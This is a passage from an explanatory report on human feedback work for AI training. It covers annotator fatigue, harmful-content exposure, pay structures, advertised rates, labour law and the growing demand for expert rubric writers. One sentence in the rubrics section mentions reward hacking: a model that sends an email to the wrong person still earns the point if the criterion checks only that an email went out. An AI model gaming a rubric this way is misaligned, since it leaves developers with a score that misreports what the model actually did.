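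The user studies above can't show whether short, repetitive judgments tire people more per hour than long, varied ones, because a format that takes twice the effort per item may also halve the number of items in an hour. Short tasks can be tiring because they are monotonous and fast-paced, while long tasks strain memory more but have natural pauses, such as looking something up. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is a rare attempt to measure how quickly annotation quality declines in different formats. Its quality measure fell by 0.08 an hour for people making plain choices between two answers, 0.06 for people using a five-point scale and 0.03 for people using the paper's own method. Each group had only five annotators, so one person with unusual stamina could produce those gaps. All three formats also involve similar reading, which makes the study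 a weak test of short tasks against long ones.

Until someone runs a proper test, there is too little evidence to say which format tires annotators most. In such a test, the same annotators would work full days in each format at the same pay, with questions of known difficulty scattered through each day.

### Distress from harmful content

Evidence on distress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people decide whether material breaks a rule. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a review, describes repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, little mental health support and pressure to keep working while distressed. The review found much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, although those answers can also concern abuse or self-harm. Some workers may also move between safety labelling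 and comparisons at the same vendor and carry the strain with them. The paper has no new data, and its hypothesis that strained annotators come to prefer more comforting answers is untested.

This evidence is of little use for comparing formats. Safety labellers see disturbing material all day because of the subject of their work, and would see it in any format that involved judging the same texts. But the format does affect how much of it they read, how closely they read it, and whether they have to write about it.

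| Format | What the annotator reads | What the annotator writes |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | The request and one answer | Nothing |
| Pairwise comparison | The request and two answers | Nothing |
| Ranking | The request and every answer | Nothing |
| Critique | The request and an answer, closely enough to mark passages | Comments that may describe the harm |
| Edit | The request and an answer | A safe replacement |
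| Demonstration | The request | Usually a refusal or a safe answer |
| Rubric | The request and any background material | Criteria that may spell out what a harmful answer contains |

Ranking can reduce the amount of harmful text annotators read for a fixed amount of data, because ranking four answers gives six comparisons from four readings, while comparing them in separate pairs would take twelve. In a single ranking task, though, an annotator may have to read nine answers to one violent request. Annotators who write demonstrations don't have to read the model's harmful answers, but someone still has to supply the requests. On safety projects, people who write prompts meant to make the model fail have to invent the abuse or threats themselves, and it is unclear whether that is worse than reading them.

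### Remedies and who pays for them

The usual remedies are breaks, a change of task and a limit on hours. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) mentions breaks, higher pay and collaboration among annotators, and proposes software that considers mood and fatigue when choosing who labels what. That could improve the labels, but an annotator on a piece rate earns nothing while the software assigns her no work.

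Annotators paid per task also bear the cost of breaks. If a task takes ten minutes and pays $5, a ten-minute break every hour costs the annotator $5 an hour. To earn it back, she has to finish six tasks in the remaining 50 minutes, which means working 20% faster. If the rest makes her more accurate instead of faster, the buyer gets better data but she still loses the $5. An hourly wage moves the cost to the buyer only if breaks are paid.

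Changing tasks also takes time, because each new project has new instructions and annotators work slowly at first. Under a piece rate, they earn less during that time unless the vendor pays for training. A four-hour limit halves the income of someone who would have worked eight hours. She may spend the other four working on another platform, and then nobody benefits from the rest the limit was meant to provide.

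Many annotators spend hours between tasks without resting. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, found that 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. After an unpaid wait, people have good reason to work straight through the next batch. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, so many would have to find another way to pay for counselling. Annotators who refuse violent material can also lose pay if the vendor has no other work to offer that day.

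## How does the format affect pay?

The feedback format influences whether annotators earn a fee per task or a wage per hour. It seems to have much less effect on the hourly rate, which depends mainly on the annotator's profession and the vendor.

### Which tasks suit a piece rate

A vendor can set a fair price per task only if it can predict how long the task will take. Suppose every comparison in a project takes between 4 and 6 minutes. At $4 per comparison, annotators earn between $40 and $60 an hour. Now suppose a demonstration takes an hour on average, but some prompts need 20 minutes and others three hours. At $50 per demonstration, the easy prompts pay $150 an hour and the hard ones less than $17. Annotators who can choose will take the easy prompts, and the buyer will get few answers to the hard ones. An hourly wage avoids this problem because nobody has to guess the time in advance.

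How work is paid depends on how much the tasks vary within a project, and the format is only a rough guide to that. Comparing two professional reports took OpenAI's experts over an hour, and may be as hard to price as writing. Some vendors also pay per task for open-ended work. According to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs*, the vendor Hashlist pays engineers for each accepted test environment they build for AI systems. Hashlist sets a price for each brief, and the engineers also supply a reference solution and automatic tests, which make the result easier to check.

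The best-known evidence on piece rates comes from Safelite Glass, a US car windscreen company that moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) found that output rose by between 20% and 36%, depending on what the analysis held constant. More than half of the increase came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from keeping and hiring more productive people. Workers received about half of their individual gains as higher pay.

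In Lazear's model, a worker of ability A who produces e units an hour bears a cost of effort C(e)/A. Under an hourly wage with a minimum output, everyone produces the minimum, because doing more brings no extra pay. Under a piece rate of b per unit, less a fixed deduction K, the worker chooses e to maximize

be − K − C(e)/A

The worker therefore continues until the effort of producing one more unit is no longer worth the pay for it, b. If C(e) = e²/2, the worker chooses e = bA, so someone who is 50% more able produces 50% more. This is why piece rates attract fast workers and widen differences in output between workers.

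Unlike a plain piece rate, Safelite's plan guaranteed workers roughly their old hourly wage, so they earned the larger of that wage and their piece-rate earnings. Managers could also easily check whether a windscreen was in place. Lazear argues that firms keep hourly wages when cheaper monitoring, and perhaps better quality, is worth more to them than the lost output. He also cites a study of tree planters in British Columbia who produced more on piece rates but tired faster.

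### Counting labels without measuring care

Economists had long struggled to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages if incentives work so well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an answer. Most jobs require several kinds of effort, and an employer can often measure only some of them. If it rewards the kinds it can measure, workers neglect the rest. A fixed wage can then be the better choice, provided that workers will do reasonable work without a bonus. This can be true even when the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

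A vendor can count comparisons, but it can't easily tell how carefully someone read the answers. Suppose a comparison pays $1 and takes 4.5 minutes to do properly or 1.5 minutes to skim. A careful annotator earns $13.33 an hour and a skimmer earns $40. If the vendor checks a tenth of the labels and refuses to pay for wrong ones, a skimmer who does no better than chance loses only 5% and still earns $38. Even if the vendor checked every label, the skimmer would earn $20, 50% more than the careful annotator. So besides withholding pay for errors, the vendor has to remove people who make too many.

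Binary feedback and short comparisons are the easiest formats to price by the task, but careless work is also hardest to detect in them. An hourly wage removes the reward for skimming in every format, but it doesn't reward careful reading, and it gives annotators a reason to work slowly.

### Mercor's advice to buyers

Mercor recommends that its customers pay hourly, at least at the start of a project. It argues that piece rates encourage annotators to rush through instructions, take shortcuts and skip difficult tasks. A customer can try to correct this by paying more for complex tasks, but someone has to judge how complex each task is, and annotators will dispute the judgment.

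Paying per task is also harder when a project's instructions change, which Mercor expects to happen within a month. Each change alters how long the task takes, so the vendor has to set a new price, and agreeing on the original price can already take weeks. With hourly pay, researchers can revise the task or run several small experiments without renegotiating. Windscreen installers don't have this problem, which is a good reason to be careful about applying the Safelite result to AI training.

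Mercor concedes that under piece rates the buyer knows what each item costs and the vendor has an incentive to find more efficient methods. But it argues that saving 10% on each demonstration is trivial compared with retraining a model because the data were bad. That may well be true, but the guidance gives no experiment or data comparing quality under the two systems.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in this advice, because it sells labour by the hour and charges a fixed percentage on top of the annotator's pay. If its average markup of about 50% applied to every job, a specialist paid $100 an hour would earn Mercor $50 an hour, and a generalist paid $40 would earn it $20. Its fee would also rise if the work took longer. The guidance acknowledges part of this conflict, warning that vendors may recommend overqualified people under hourly pay.

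Mercor suggests that buyers who worry about slow work monitor each annotator's speed, add a bonus per task, or limit the paid time for each task. Mercor acknowledges that a time limit discourages people from taking complex tasks that would exceed it, much as a piece rate does.

### Advertised rates

The most current pay data come from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board recalculates every day. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Together with the board's other pages, it gives these figures:

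| Kind of work | Roles included | Median hourly rate | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | All countries | $50 | $35–$150 |
| AI evaluation and rating | All countries | $50 | $25–$120 |
| Coding and software evaluation | All countries | $60 | $35–$140 |
| Robotics and physical AI data | All countries | $14 | $12–$75 |
| Red-teaming and AI safety | Open to US residents | $90 | – |
| Maths and science | Open to US residents | $90 | – |

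Evaluation and rating, the category closest to binary feedback and comparisons, pays the same as the median for the whole board. Writing doesn't appear to pay more. Mindrift's *Remote freelance writing jobs* lists pay of up to $30 an hour for its English writers in 2026. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Writer Jobs* gave a US average of $24.29 in June, although job sites differ in how they estimate pay and define a writer. These sources cover different vendors and countries, so they don't establish that rating pays better than writing, but they are evidence against a large premium for writing.

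Many vendors pay annotators the same hourly rate for rating as for writing. OpenTrain AI's *Content Producer for AI Training and Editorial Work* (2026) offers $40 to $65 an hour for a job that combines developing, reviewing and rating material. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, offered up to $30 an hour for assessing AI-generated writing, reviewing other writers' work and writing original answers.

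All these figures show the pay offered rather than what workers earned. Each listing counts equally toward the median, whether it leads to no hires or hundreds, and some listings are more than a year old. AITraining.jobs earns referral fees from some vendors and ranks their roles higher on some pages. The fees don't directly change the medians, but they give the board a reason to make the work look attractive.

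The categories are also very loose. AITraining.jobs uses its AI evaluation category for a job interviewing engineers, although the interviewer never judges a model's answer. Mindrift's $70 job to record videos in a living room appears under "Writing & Content".

### Format or profession?

One way to test the effect of format is to keep it fixed and see how much pay still varies. In each of these listings on AITraining.jobs, the annotator mainly judges work that someone or something else has produced:

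| What the annotator judges | Vendor | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | micro1 | $12–$15 |
| Chat and search results | IXO | $15–$38 |
| Prompts and responses | micro1 | $40–$70 |
| Software changes by AI agents | Sovrano AI | Up to $100 |
| Code | Braintrust | $75–$105 |
| Slide decks | Terac | $110 |

The job at the bottom pays about eight times as much as the *AI Video Evaluator* job at the top. Even between the two micro1 jobs, the midpoints of the pay ranges differ by a factor of four. Location may explain part of the gap, because micro1 accepts video evaluators in most countries, while Sovrano AI's *Coding Expert, AI Trainer* role is open in 16 countries. But the required skills clearly matter. Terac wants business professionals for its slide decks, and Braintrust wants software engineers for its code.

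Comparing formats within a single profession is harder because so many listings combine formats. There is a little evidence from software, where jobs evaluating code pay more than the $60 median for all coding roles. Engineers therefore don't seem to accept less for judging code than for other coding work.

Lazear's model helps explain this. Workers compare a job with what they could earn elsewhere, and a lawyer's alternatives are just as good whether the vendor wants a comparison or a critique. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, recruiters now offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. Format still affects pay indirectly if it determines whether the buyer needs a lawyer.

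Pay also varies between platforms within the same professional category. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform in a typical category advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In maths and science, the median is $114 at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible. The widest gap is in law, medicine and finance, where the median is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category is broad, so the two platforms may be looking for quite different people.

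Pay differs widely between vendors even within narrower fields, although these figures include roles in all countries. Hourly rates range from $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO in law, and from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake in medicine and nursing. Seniority and location probably explain some of the difference, and which developers a vendor supplies may explain some too, but the rate card doesn't show how much each contributes. Still, an annotator looking for a higher hourly rate would probably gain more by changing vendor than by switching from comparisons to demonstrations.

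### What US data workers report

Workers describe the work much less favorably than the advertisements do. The Communications Workers of America ran its survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 with TechEquity, which campaigns for economic fairness in the tech industry. The two groups also interviewed 15 of the respondents. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their jobs included rating search results, evaluating chatbots, moderating content and writing.

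The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. The survey's annual figure of $22,620 assumes 52 weeks of work. 45% of respondents relied on this job alone, 25% received public assistance, and 22% had at some point been homeless because they couldn't afford housing.

| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage | Not paid for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 | 56% |
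| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 | 10% |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 | 25% |

The survey gives the share of contractors as 23% in one passage and 19% in another, and its median wage for contractors is based on only 21 answers. It also attributes the 25% figure for unpaid training to employees in general, but the overall rate would then be about 31%, not the 26% the survey reports. The figure probably refers to part-time employees.

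Qualification tests go unpaid more often than training. In the survey, 53% of respondents said they were not paid for their time on tests, and a worker who passes may still get no tasks. Waiting takes even more time. The survey also found that 85% had to stay available when there were no tasks, and 26% waited more than eight hours a week. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce pay from $15 to $11.76 an hour, below Missouri's minimum wage of $13.75 at the time. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their pay with waiting included, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

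Time limits affect both pay and quality. Vendors gave 69% of respondents an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short for accurate work. A third escalated or skipped tasks every week for this reason. One Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours. A former Outlier worker said that on some projects a task expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished lost the whole hour's pay.

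The same worker described a project that paid a particularly risky kind of piece rate. Annotators had two hours to make a model fail, and they earned nothing if it didn't. A better model therefore reduced their pay, even if they worked just as well. Payment by result makes sense when workers control the result, but here the result depended heavily on the model.

Many respondents didn't know how vendors were scoring them. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. Unclear scoring weakens any incentive scheme, since people can't improve their work if they don't know why a reviewer rejected it. One Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down an answer,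 and that managers advised raising the average with more good work instead of appealing.

The results aren't representative of all US annotators. The union and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and the sample includes many raters working on Google products. This helps explain why the median wage is less than a third of the $50 that AITraining.jobs reports. The advertisements are also more than a year newer and include many specialist jobs. The survey doesn't break its results down by format, so it can't be used to compare the waiting times or earnings of people who write answers with those of people who rate them.

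Some workers value the jobs despite all this. Thirty-four percent of respondents reported a disability, and several interviewees said remote, flexible work was the only kind they could manage. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a young journalist who checks AI-generated videos for Meta says the job gives him enough financial stability to keep freelancing.

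### From the advertised rate to effective pay

Two older estimates suggest how much unpaid time to expect. ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, cites an International Labour Organization (ILO) finding that workers on online platforms spent 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. At that ratio, a rate of $50 per paid hour would come to $37.50 per hour worked. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, which found that they worked 22.7 hours a week and were paid for 14.8. That would reduce the $50 rate to $32.60 per hour worked.

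These averages don't show how a project's length affects pay. For example, a US contractor who accepts work at $50 an hour might spend 3 unpaid hours on a qualification test and 5 on training before she starts. For every 20 paid hours, she might also wait 4 hours for tasks and work 2 hours beyond the time limits.

| | Long project | Short project | Early cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 60 | 20 | 10 |
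| Test and training | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Work beyond the time limits | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| All hours | 86 | 34 | 21 |
| Earnings | $3,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Effective hourly pay | $34.88 | $29.41 | $23.81 |

If the vendor paid for the test and training, her effective pay would rise from $23.81 to $42.86 on the cancelled project, but only from $34.88 to $39.53 on the long one. Paid training therefore matters most when projects are short or likely to end early.

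The format affects pay through each kind of unpaid time. Writing rubrics or detailed critiques usually requires more instruction than clicking on the better answer, so a cancellation wastes more unpaid training. Demonstrations vary more in length and are more likely to exceed a fixed time limit. Short, simple tasks need less preparation, but many people can do them and the tasks may run out quickly. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told the union that good work there disappears fast and that people spend a lot of unpaid time searching for it.

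A US contractor also pays both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. The employer's share costs her roughly 6% or 7% of her earnings, which an employee on the same hourly rate would keep.

### Contractors or employees

Mercor advises buyers to hire annotators as contractors because project lengths are unpredictable. It points out that contractors can set their own schedules, use their own tools and work for several clients. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* offers workers similar flexibility, letting them opt into projects that suit their skills. This may be a good arrangement for a lawyer who wants a few hours of extra work in the evenings.

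Contractors in the United States also have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Employers can pay employees by the piece, but the total still has to reach the minimum wage for all the hours worked. California also requires employers to pay piece-rate employees separately for rest breaks and other time when they aren't producing anything. In principle, employee status would therefore solve some of the problems with unpaid waiting and breaks. But only 30% of the union's respondents said they received pay when no tasks were available, even though about four in five were employees.

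Whatever the contract says, a company in California that treats a worker as a contractor generally has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A vendor whose usual business is selling annotations could find the second condition hard to prove. Annotators sued Scale AI in 2024 and Surge AI in 2025 in California, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as contractors. Close monitoring and strict time limits help vendors limit hourly costs, but they can strengthen such claims because they are evidence of control. Mercor warns buyers in its guidance that their choice of incentives affects their legal risk, and presents handling that risk as part of its service.

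In Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), Catherine Bracy of TechEquity argues that tech companies use layers of outsourcing to try to avoid liability. The survey's organizers want developers to share responsibility as joint employers, and they want vendors to pay workers for time spent training and waiting, explain their scoring and offer fair appeals. Unions have already won some raises, including one in 2023 for raters who work on Google's search engine. With the Alphabet union's support, their pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14.

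European rules go further than most US law. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers online work as well as driving and delivery. When the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing payment, and workers can ask a person to review the decision. An annotator in Europe could therefore receive an explanation for a rejected task, which many of the American respondents never did.

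Members of the International Labour Organization agreed in 2025 to work towards a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one couldn't take effect before mid-2027.

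## Which formats need expert annotators?

A lawyer costs about the same per hour in any format, so a developer could save a lot of money by finding a format that doesn't need lawyers. Comparisons could be that format for work where judging an answer takes less skill than producing one. People often assume that judging always takes less skill, but for some work that assumption is badly wrong.

### Judging and producing

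Judging an answer often takes less expertise than producing one, because the annotator only has to test the answer on the screen, not search among many possibilities. Someone who could never solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, and checking takes a minute while solving takes perhaps half an hour. Similarly, a person who can't program can click a button on a website and see whether it works. Developers can also make judging easier, as OpenAI did by giving WebGPT's annotators references to check claims against. A careful reader can often check claims this way without knowing the topic.

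In GDPval, judging work took about a quarter as long as producing it, but OpenAI recruited experienced professionals for both. The time saved therefore doesn't show whether less qualified people could have done the judging.

The assumption that laypeople can pick the better answer fails first when errors are plausible. In *Feeding the machine* (The Verge, 2025), Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field describe models that pass bar exams but invent case law, and pass accountancy exams but pick the wrong cells in a spreadsheet. An invented case can have a realistic name, court and date, which may reassure a layperson, but a lawyer knows to look it up. If annotators keep preferring answers with invented cases, training will produce more of them.

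Judging long technical work can require broader knowledge than producing it, even though judging takes less time. Someone who builds a financial model can use the method they know best, and they know why each formula is there. A judge has to follow whatever method the builder chose, and may need to know several. Quick tests are of limited use, because code can run and still be inefficient, and a total can look sensible even when one of 300 formulas refers to the wrong row.

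Some faults are obvious only to a practitioner, often because something is missing. A lesson plan can be accurate and well organised but take 70 minutes to teach when the class lasts 45. Advice on helping an unresponsive neighbour can be correct in every sentence but leave out the defibrillator, and a layperson would find nothing to object to.

### What each format requires beyond subject knowledge

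A good doctor or engineer can still be a poor annotator, because each format needs skills that have little to do with the subject. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset is useful for examining these skills because it contains several feedback formats for the same kinds of task. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the critiques and edits, and a companion paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), describes the comparisons.

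NVIDIA took requests that real users had sent to chatbots and collected two answers to each from a pool of 17 models. Three to five annotators independently reviewed each pair. Under the guidelines, each annotator rated both answers on five scales, wrote a critique of each, chose the better one, indicated how strongly they preferred it, and briefly justified the choice. NVIDIA then gave some of the answers, with their critiques, to separate groups of annotators to edit.

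Binary feedback requires annotators to agree on how good an answer has to be to pass. Suppose two annotators would rank ten answers in the same order, but one approves the best seven and the other the best four. They would agree on every comparison but disagree on three of the ten labels. Expertise doesn't solve this, and may make it worse if a physicist fails an explanation for children because it simplifies. Rating scales have the same weakness. NVIDIA let annotators see both answers before finalising either critique, which Wang and colleagues say kept the annotators from being too harsh about minor faults.

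An annotator comparing two answers has to weigh different merits against each other. One answer may be complete but 900 words long, while the other is short and clear but omits a rare exception. Knowing the subject helps the annotator notice the omission, but how much it matters also depends on who is asking. For code, NVIDIA told annotators to consider the usual criteria and also whether the program had enough comments and followed established style.

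Calibration matters again when annotators are asked how strongly they prefer one response over another. Preferences from annotators at the vendor Scale AI clustered around "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts. But Translated handled all the non-English questions, which may have been easier and produced more similar answers, so the difference could also come from the questions.

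A ranking requires the same weighing of merits, and the annotator also has to apply it consistently from the first answer to the last.

An annotator writing a critique has to explain a judgment well enough for someone else to act on it. Someone may sense that a proof is wrong but be unable to point to the faulty step. NVIDIA asked annotators for 50 to 250 words on each answer, without references to the other one. It also wanted every critique in English, including critiques of answers in Korean or Polish, so annotators of those answers needed to know English as well as the language of the answer. They would not have needed English just to click on the better answer.

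Editors have to write well and follow other people's comments. NVIDIA's first editors often ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed. In a sample of general and scientific tasks that NVIDIA later had redone, the bad edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it.

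Editing answers about code was closer to writing a demonstration. These answers grew by an average of 782 characters, compared with 34 for answers to general questions, probably because editors added explanations or handled cases that the originals had missed. NVIDIA excluded from editing the answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because editors couldn't improve them, and those rated not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite.

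A complete rewrite is a demonstration, so the annotator must be able to produce good work without a draft to react to. A lawyer may recognise a bad clause immediately but still need a day to draft a good one. Reasoning traces add another difficulty, because experts may struggle to spell out steps they take automatically.

### NVIDIA's entry requirements

NVIDIA set higher entry requirements for some subjects than for others:

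| Subject | Vendor | Comparisons | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 18,638 | Basic screening |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) | Scale AI | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | Scale AI | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Languages other than English | Translated | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |

Just over half of the comparisons therefore came from annotators who had to meet an extra requirement. Within each subject, the same people wrote the critiques and made the comparisons, so the requirement was the same for both tasks.

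That overlap limits what we can learn about format from the dataset. When one person does both jobs in a single task, the requirement has to be high enough for the harder job, so NVIDIA couldn't have set a lower one for comparisons alone. It also didn't test how people without degrees would do on the chemistry questions. The requirements show what a careful buyer thought it needed, but a cheaper group might have managed some of the work. The requirements are also modest, since an undergraduate degree is far less than the 14 years of experience that GDPval's experts averaged.

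Vendors also seem to recruit by profession first. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, describes Mercor as offering experts in fields such as banking and medicine for work that includes human feedback, demonstrations and rubrics. An investment banker in its network could compare two answers on one project and write an example answer on the next.

### From rating answers to writing rubrics

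Rubrics let a specialist make a judgment once, which someone else or a model can then apply. For example, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians from 60 countries to write the criteria for HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, and a model checks answers against them. *Feeding the machine* describes one question, about an unresponsive neighbour. An answer earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. The question has 16 more criteria, and the whole benchmark has nearly 50,000.

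If the specialist writes criteria that a non-specialist can apply, the layperson who couldn't tell that the defibrillator was missing can check for it, and so can a model. Anyone who can read can check whether a response "tells the user to push hard and fast in the centre of the chest", but a scorer needs to know what sound advice is to judge whether it "gives sound advice on CPR".

Writing criteria like these is closer to an examiner's job than a practitioner's. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares it to designing the bar exam. The person writing the criteria has to separate what is essential from personal habit, decide how many points each criterion is worth, and anticipate answers that meet the criteria without completing the task. For example, a criterion that checks only whether a model sent an email would reward an email to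 the wrong person.

Workers told Dzieza and Field that they often spent 10 hours or more refining one rubric. Some projects also require workers to write a request that stumps the current model and an ideal answer to it.

Ten hours is a lot for one question, but that time is spread over every answer the rubric scores. If a physician could judge an answer directly in 10 minutes, a 10-hour rubric would take as much physician time as judging 60 answers. Judging 1,000 answers directly would take 167 hours, while the rubric would still take only 10. Large numbers of answers are normal in reinforcement learning because the model attempts the same questions repeatedly. A comparison, by contrast, covers only the two answers that the annotator read, although a reward model can generalise from many comparisons.

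The total demand for specialist time can still be enormous. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 500 people. Vendors need this many partly because they divide each field finely. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, described starting with every industry a consulting firm serves, then listing the kinds of consulting it does in each, and then every kind of report.

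Some expertise doesn't fit into a rubric, however. Vendors say legal work has been harder to check with rubrics than software or finance. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the developer Cohere, argues that reinforcement learning optimizes for a single measure of success and works poorly when several conflicting values matter. A lawyer comparing two briefs can weigh a bold argument against the risk of annoying the judge, while a rubric writer has to decide in advance how many points each is worth.

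### Generalists and specialists

This division of labour is bad for generalists, because a model can do much of the repetitive scoring that developers used to pay them for.

Developers' hiring has also shifted toward experts. In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, which Foody took as a sign of a larger change. By late 2025, about 30% of the annotators at another vendor, Invisible Technologies, had a master's degree or a PhD. The clearest shift was at xAI, the developer of Grok, which Business Insider reported in September 2025 had laid off about 500 annotators as it moved away from generalists. The company said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

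But developers didn't stop buying simpler work. *Feeding the machine* reports that Edwin Chen, the founder of the vendor Surge AI, said demand for older kinds of data was still growing alongside demand for the new ones. Chen sells both, but Mercor's projects support his claim. In one of them, a graphic designer called Lindsay, whom Dzieza interviewed, joined about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta in 2025. The work paid $21 an hour and later $16, and required no training in design.

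Lindsay's case also shows why we shouldn't infer what a task requires from who does it. A journalist who spoke to the Reuters Institute worked for Invisible Technologies on jobs such as anonymising images and identifying Urdu and English, and found them very different from journalism. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. When such people need work, a vendor can advertise how many of its annotators have degrees while selling little specialist labour.

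### Will demand for specialists last?

Foody argues that demand will last because reinforcement learning improves a model at the tasks it practises and at fairly similar ones, but not much further. Developers would then need new rubrics for every kind of work they want to automate. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* makes the remaining market look large. It finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five prompts in the 29 benchmarks it covers. Among healthcare practitioners, the figure is 12 of 89.

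Developers won't necessarily pay to fill a gap in the map, though. They may not expect to profit from automating the occupation, or their models may already do the work well without special training. The map also leaves out the private tests that developers commission. Mercor, which drew the map, profits when a developer decides to fill a gap.

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reached a conclusion similar to Foody's. Developers' spending on data was rising. Kang reasoned that if they were right about general intelligence, they would instead need less human data as their models improved, and eventually none. He expected high-quality human data in each field to become the main bottleneck, and developers to buy more whenever workflows changed.

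Models have improved greatly since Foody and Kang made these arguments in late 2025, but demand has not collapsed. Mercor's revenue was still growing quickly in the first half of 2026, and Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, found platforms still recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more in late November. Neither fact proves that models generalise poorly, since a developer might also buy more data because it has more money or wants to improve faster.

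The boom may not continue, partly because rubrics are reusable. A comparison between two weak answers becomes less useful once the model stops giving such answers, so developers need new comparisons for each new model. But a good rubric can stay useful for several models, so a developer that owns enough rubrics for tax returns may need only occasional updates. Models may also write some of the rubrics. Careerflow's *How Mercor Became a Global Talent Marketplace for AI Teams* mentions companies experimenting with this, although it gives no results.

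Vendors depend on a few customers, who can also change their methods quickly. Appen, an older Australian vendor that earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, lost 97% of its market value between August 2020 and late 2025.

Better models can, for a while, increase the specialist time each rubric takes. A linguist in Dzieza's feature used to submit three or four rubrics a week, each built on a question the model couldn't answer. By late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on even obscure theories and Indigenous languages. If his hours stayed the same, each rubric took at least three times as long. A developer may pay that much for rubrics that target the last few weaknesses in a valuable field, but at some point it will stop.

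The linguist's project ended, and five months later he still had no work. When he looked for another project, he found vendors asking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. Total demand for specialists can therefore keep growing while individual specialists run out of work. Even those who find new projects may not keep them for long. Longreads (2026) excerpted an account of writing rubrics by a screenwriter named Fowler, who got and lost places on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

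## Which formats are sent to lower-wage countries?

Developers have bought every feedback format from lower-wage countries. Simple labelling is the best-known case, but many of the contractors who wrote demonstrations and ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT also came from poorer countries. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi and 17% were American. The subject of the work and the buyer's cost of checking it seem to explain where it is done better than the format does.

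### What makes a task easy to move

The economists Gene Grossman and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg offer a theory of which work moves in *Trading Tasks* (2008). They treat production as a long list of tasks, and a firm decides for each one whether to use workers at home or abroad. Foreign workers earn less, but some tasks take more labour when the people doing them are far away. The firm moves task i abroad if

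βt(i)w* < w

Here w is the wage at home and w* the wage abroad. The product βt(i) is the number of foreign hours needed to replace one hour at home. The factor t(i) depends on the task, while β is the same for all tasks and falls as communication gets cheaper.

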